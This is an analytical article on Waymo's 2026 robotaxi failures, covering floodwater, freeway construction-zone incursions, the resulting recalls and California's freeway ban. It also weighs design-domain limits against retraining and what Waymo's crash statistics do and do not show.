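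The software had already detected the water, so training it on more pictures of floods would probably not have helped. The car needed a better response, which is hard to specify. Water hides the road surface, making the water's depth difficult to judge. Most wet patches are shallow, and a car that stopped for every one on a 40 mph road could cause a rear-end collision. Slowing down is enough for a puddle but not for a flood. Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the depth or overestimated the danger of stopping.

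A car can also recognise a signal but stop obeying it when the person giving it is hidden from view. In May a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and filed a recall for the fault on 19 November.

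### Roadworks missed or overruled

The June freeway recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs in April and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says that in the May incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo doesn't say in the filing how many of the seven cars had each fault.

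Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, remembered construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. "And it sped up," Slade said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A person could evidently tell that something was wrong, but his account doesn't show whether the software failed to detect the warnings or detected them and continued anyway.

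The two faults can also combine. Imagine a car with a hazard ahead in its own lane, next to a lane that may be closed. It changes lanes if

p × C < H

where p is the probability that the next lane is closed, C is the cost of entering a closed lane, and H is the cost of staying behind the hazard. If H is 1 and C is 2, the car changes lanes unless it is at least 50% sure that the lane is closed. If engineers raise C to 20, a 5% suspicion is enough to keep it out. A higher priority for closures therefore makes up for some uncertainty in recognition. It doesn't help if the software puts the chance of a closure at 1%, and it makes the car avoid open lanes that merely have a stray cone beside them. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs these risks, so the numbers are only an illustration.

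Waymo's June update addressed both faults. It helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might already be inside one. It also helped cars respond better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and let remote workers help more when a car entered a zone.

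### Four rounds of incursions

The incursions continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and Tiền Phong describe the later incidents from Waymo's filing for recall 26E086. The table combines their accounts with the June recall report.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or roadworks | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
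| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Tightened its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added limits on 10 and 11 November and stopped all driverless freeway rides |

The June update seemed to work when the cars returned. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and began restoring public rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying it was returning to freeways across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". The incidents in the second freeway recall began about two months later.

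California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

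The dates of the last incidents are uncertain. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that, according to the DMV's spokesperson, three cars entered roadworks near Burlingame on 5 November. Waymo's filing lists three cars entering a coned-off zone on 9 November. These may be two events or one event with two reported dates. This matters for judging the 6 November limits, because an incident on 5 November isn't evidence against them.

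Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The DMV called them "recurring", which fits the table better. However, 15 of the 24 incursions happened on just three days, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent failures would be. Several cars with the same software may have encountered the same closure, as both cars in the Phoenix collisions encountered the same pickup.

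It is also unclear how much the June update helped. There were 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By autumn the recalled fleet was 16% larger and Waymo had added freeway rides in Austin, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. Checking this would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period, though the number of closures the cars met would be a better basis for comparison. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes Waymo as saying in May that its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that pace, 13 incursions in 38 days would be one for about every 29,000 zones passed. Most of those zones were presumably on city streets, though, so the failure rate at freeway closures was probably much higher.

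### Keeping the cars away

Engineers can keep a robot out of a situation instead of teaching it to handle it. A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which it is permitted to drive. Waymo files a statement and map of its approved domain with California's regulators. After the San Antonio flood, the company narrowed its cars' domain with weather controls and map changes, to keep them off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely.

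The main advantage of limits is speed. Waymo applied the flood limits to every affected car on the day of the incident, whereas the freeway software update began four weeks after the May incursions and took another two weeks to reach all the cars. A limit also needs no training examples, and it leaves the policy unchanged, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. NHTSA still treated the flood limits as an interim measure and, in its reply to the recall, told Waymo to describe the actual remedy in an amended report.

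In May Waymo suspended all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. A day later, just before a holiday weekend, it withdrew from freeways in four markets. Waymo's cars could no longer take a freeway to San Francisco's airport, according to SFist (2026). Losing freeways can also make rides longer and change how their price compares with Uber's or Lyft's, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Using city streets instead may also add some risk, because they have more junctions and pedestrians.

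Keeping the cars off freeways also limits learning, because they can't record the freeway closures that engineers need to study to fix the problem. Waymo has kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, who can take over when the car makes a mistake and so provide human corrections to learn from. But the test fleet probably covers far fewer miles than the public service did, so it will encounter fewer unusual closures.

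A partial limit works only if someone can predict where the rare situation will occur. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. Suppose 50 of 500,000 rides would meet deep water, and a weather rule cancels 2% of all rides, including 40 of those 50. The rule also cancels 9,960 rides that would have stayed dry, or 249 for each ride it keeps out of deep water, and ten cars still reach deep water. A broader rule would stop more of those ten but cancel more harmless rides.

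Retraining can reduce the number of cars that drive into floods the weather rule misses. If a better policy stopped at deep water nine times in ten, only one of the ten cars would drive in. This assumes that the missed floods are no harder for the car than other floods, but a sudden flood on a clear evening might be hard both to forecast and to recognise.

In May, after Waymo's limits on flooded roads took effect, an empty robotaxi still stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, KJZZ (2026) reports. Waymo may not have predicted that flood, or the street may have been too slow for the limits, which applied to higher-speed roads. Suspending service in whole cities depended less on an exact forecast but cancelled many more rides.

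Road agencies schedule many freeway roadworks, so a map can exclude them if the schedule is accurate and reaches the company in time. But closures after crashes are not scheduled, and neither are traffic breaks, in which police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In early November, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers says it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

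The limits of 6 November were meant to make such encounters less likely, but three cars entered a coned-off zone three days later. Waymo might have lacked information about those roadworks, or the cars might have been on a stretch it considered safe. On 11 November, Waymo withdrew from freeways altogether, so it no longer had to predict closures there but could not offer any freeway rides.

Waymo could also set limits in response to events. When the first car meets an unexpected closure, Waymo could change the map and divert the cars behind it. This might prevent some of the clusters, but only if the first car or a remote worker recognises the closure, because a car that drives through the cones without detecting a problem sends no warning.

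### The safety record

Waymo's overall crash record is good. In its own analysis, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, and Potter gives Waymo's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

There is some support from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute cautions that the comparison is difficult because crash-reporting rules differ for people and machines. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million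 miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year because more of them were on the road.

A low average is compatible with a serious weakness in a rare situation. The overall crash rate is

r = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of miles driven in situation i and rᵢ is the crash rate there. Take a distance over which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes and Waymo's cars have 18. If one mile in 10,000 were in a closed freeway lane, and the cars crashed there at 50 times the average human rate, those miles would add 100 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.5 crashes. The reduction would shrink from 82% to 81.5%.

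The actual incursions had even less effect on the average, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents of October and November. Crash statistics don't count a car that speeds past road workers without hitting them. At the time of the June recall, NHTSA's data listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, and none involved roadworks, although Waymo's own filing lists six cars that had driven into Phoenix roadworks in April. Eleven incursions without a collision are also too few to rule out a collision rate of nearly one in four.

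The average also comes mostly from driving on roads other than freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and withdrew them in May 2026, so freeway miles are probably a small part of the 270 million. A strong record on city streets is a good reason to let the cars keep driving there, as California did, but it is weaker evidence of how they behave at a freeway closure at night.

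A failure that is rare per mile can still happen repeatedly in a large fleet. El Español reported that Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, which is about 22 million miles in 40 days. At that rate, the 11 autumn incursions amount to one every two million miles, a distance the fleet covers in less than four days.

The danger of a robotaxi driving into a closed lane also falls mostly on the people working there, while passengers and other road users benefit from the lower crash rate. That lower average would justify accepting the danger only if there were no other way to keep the benefit, and restricting freeway driving keeps most of it.

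### What Waymo has not disclosed

Whether the June update failed depends on how closely the autumn closures resembled the earlier ones. The April closures had ramp signs, and the May ones had cones. According to Tiền Phong, cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the eight closures between 1 October and 6 November, and cones marked the one on 9 November. The cones were therefore not new, but the layout, lighting and traffic may have been new, and Waymo's public descriptions don't cover them.

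Waymo describes the repair in equally general terms. It credited the return to freeways to "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), and said it had used simulation and testing during the pause. The June recall report doesn't say whether engineers retrained a policy or rewrote rules, how many closures they tested, or whether they kept any kinds of closure out of training for use as a test. Waymo can generate rare scenes with its world model, but the report doesn't say whether it did so for roadworks.

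Several explanations fit the autumn incidents. The update may have worked only for closures like those of April and May, or it may have made every kind of incursion less likely without eliminating any. Alternatively, a later software release may have undone part of the update, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. The first listed incident came two months after public rides returned, which would fit a regression, but also a gradual return to freeways or a busy October for roadworks.

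Waymo could narrow down the cause by running the June software and the October software through simulations of the autumn closures. If only the October version entered the closed lanes, a later change would be the likely cause. If both did, the update had probably never covered those closures. Running both versions through the May closures as well would show whether the original repair still worked.

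Fixing the failures behind the recorded incidents won't be enough for California to lift the ban. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. To provide it, Waymo will need separate results for detection and response, from closures its engineers didn't use to build the fix.
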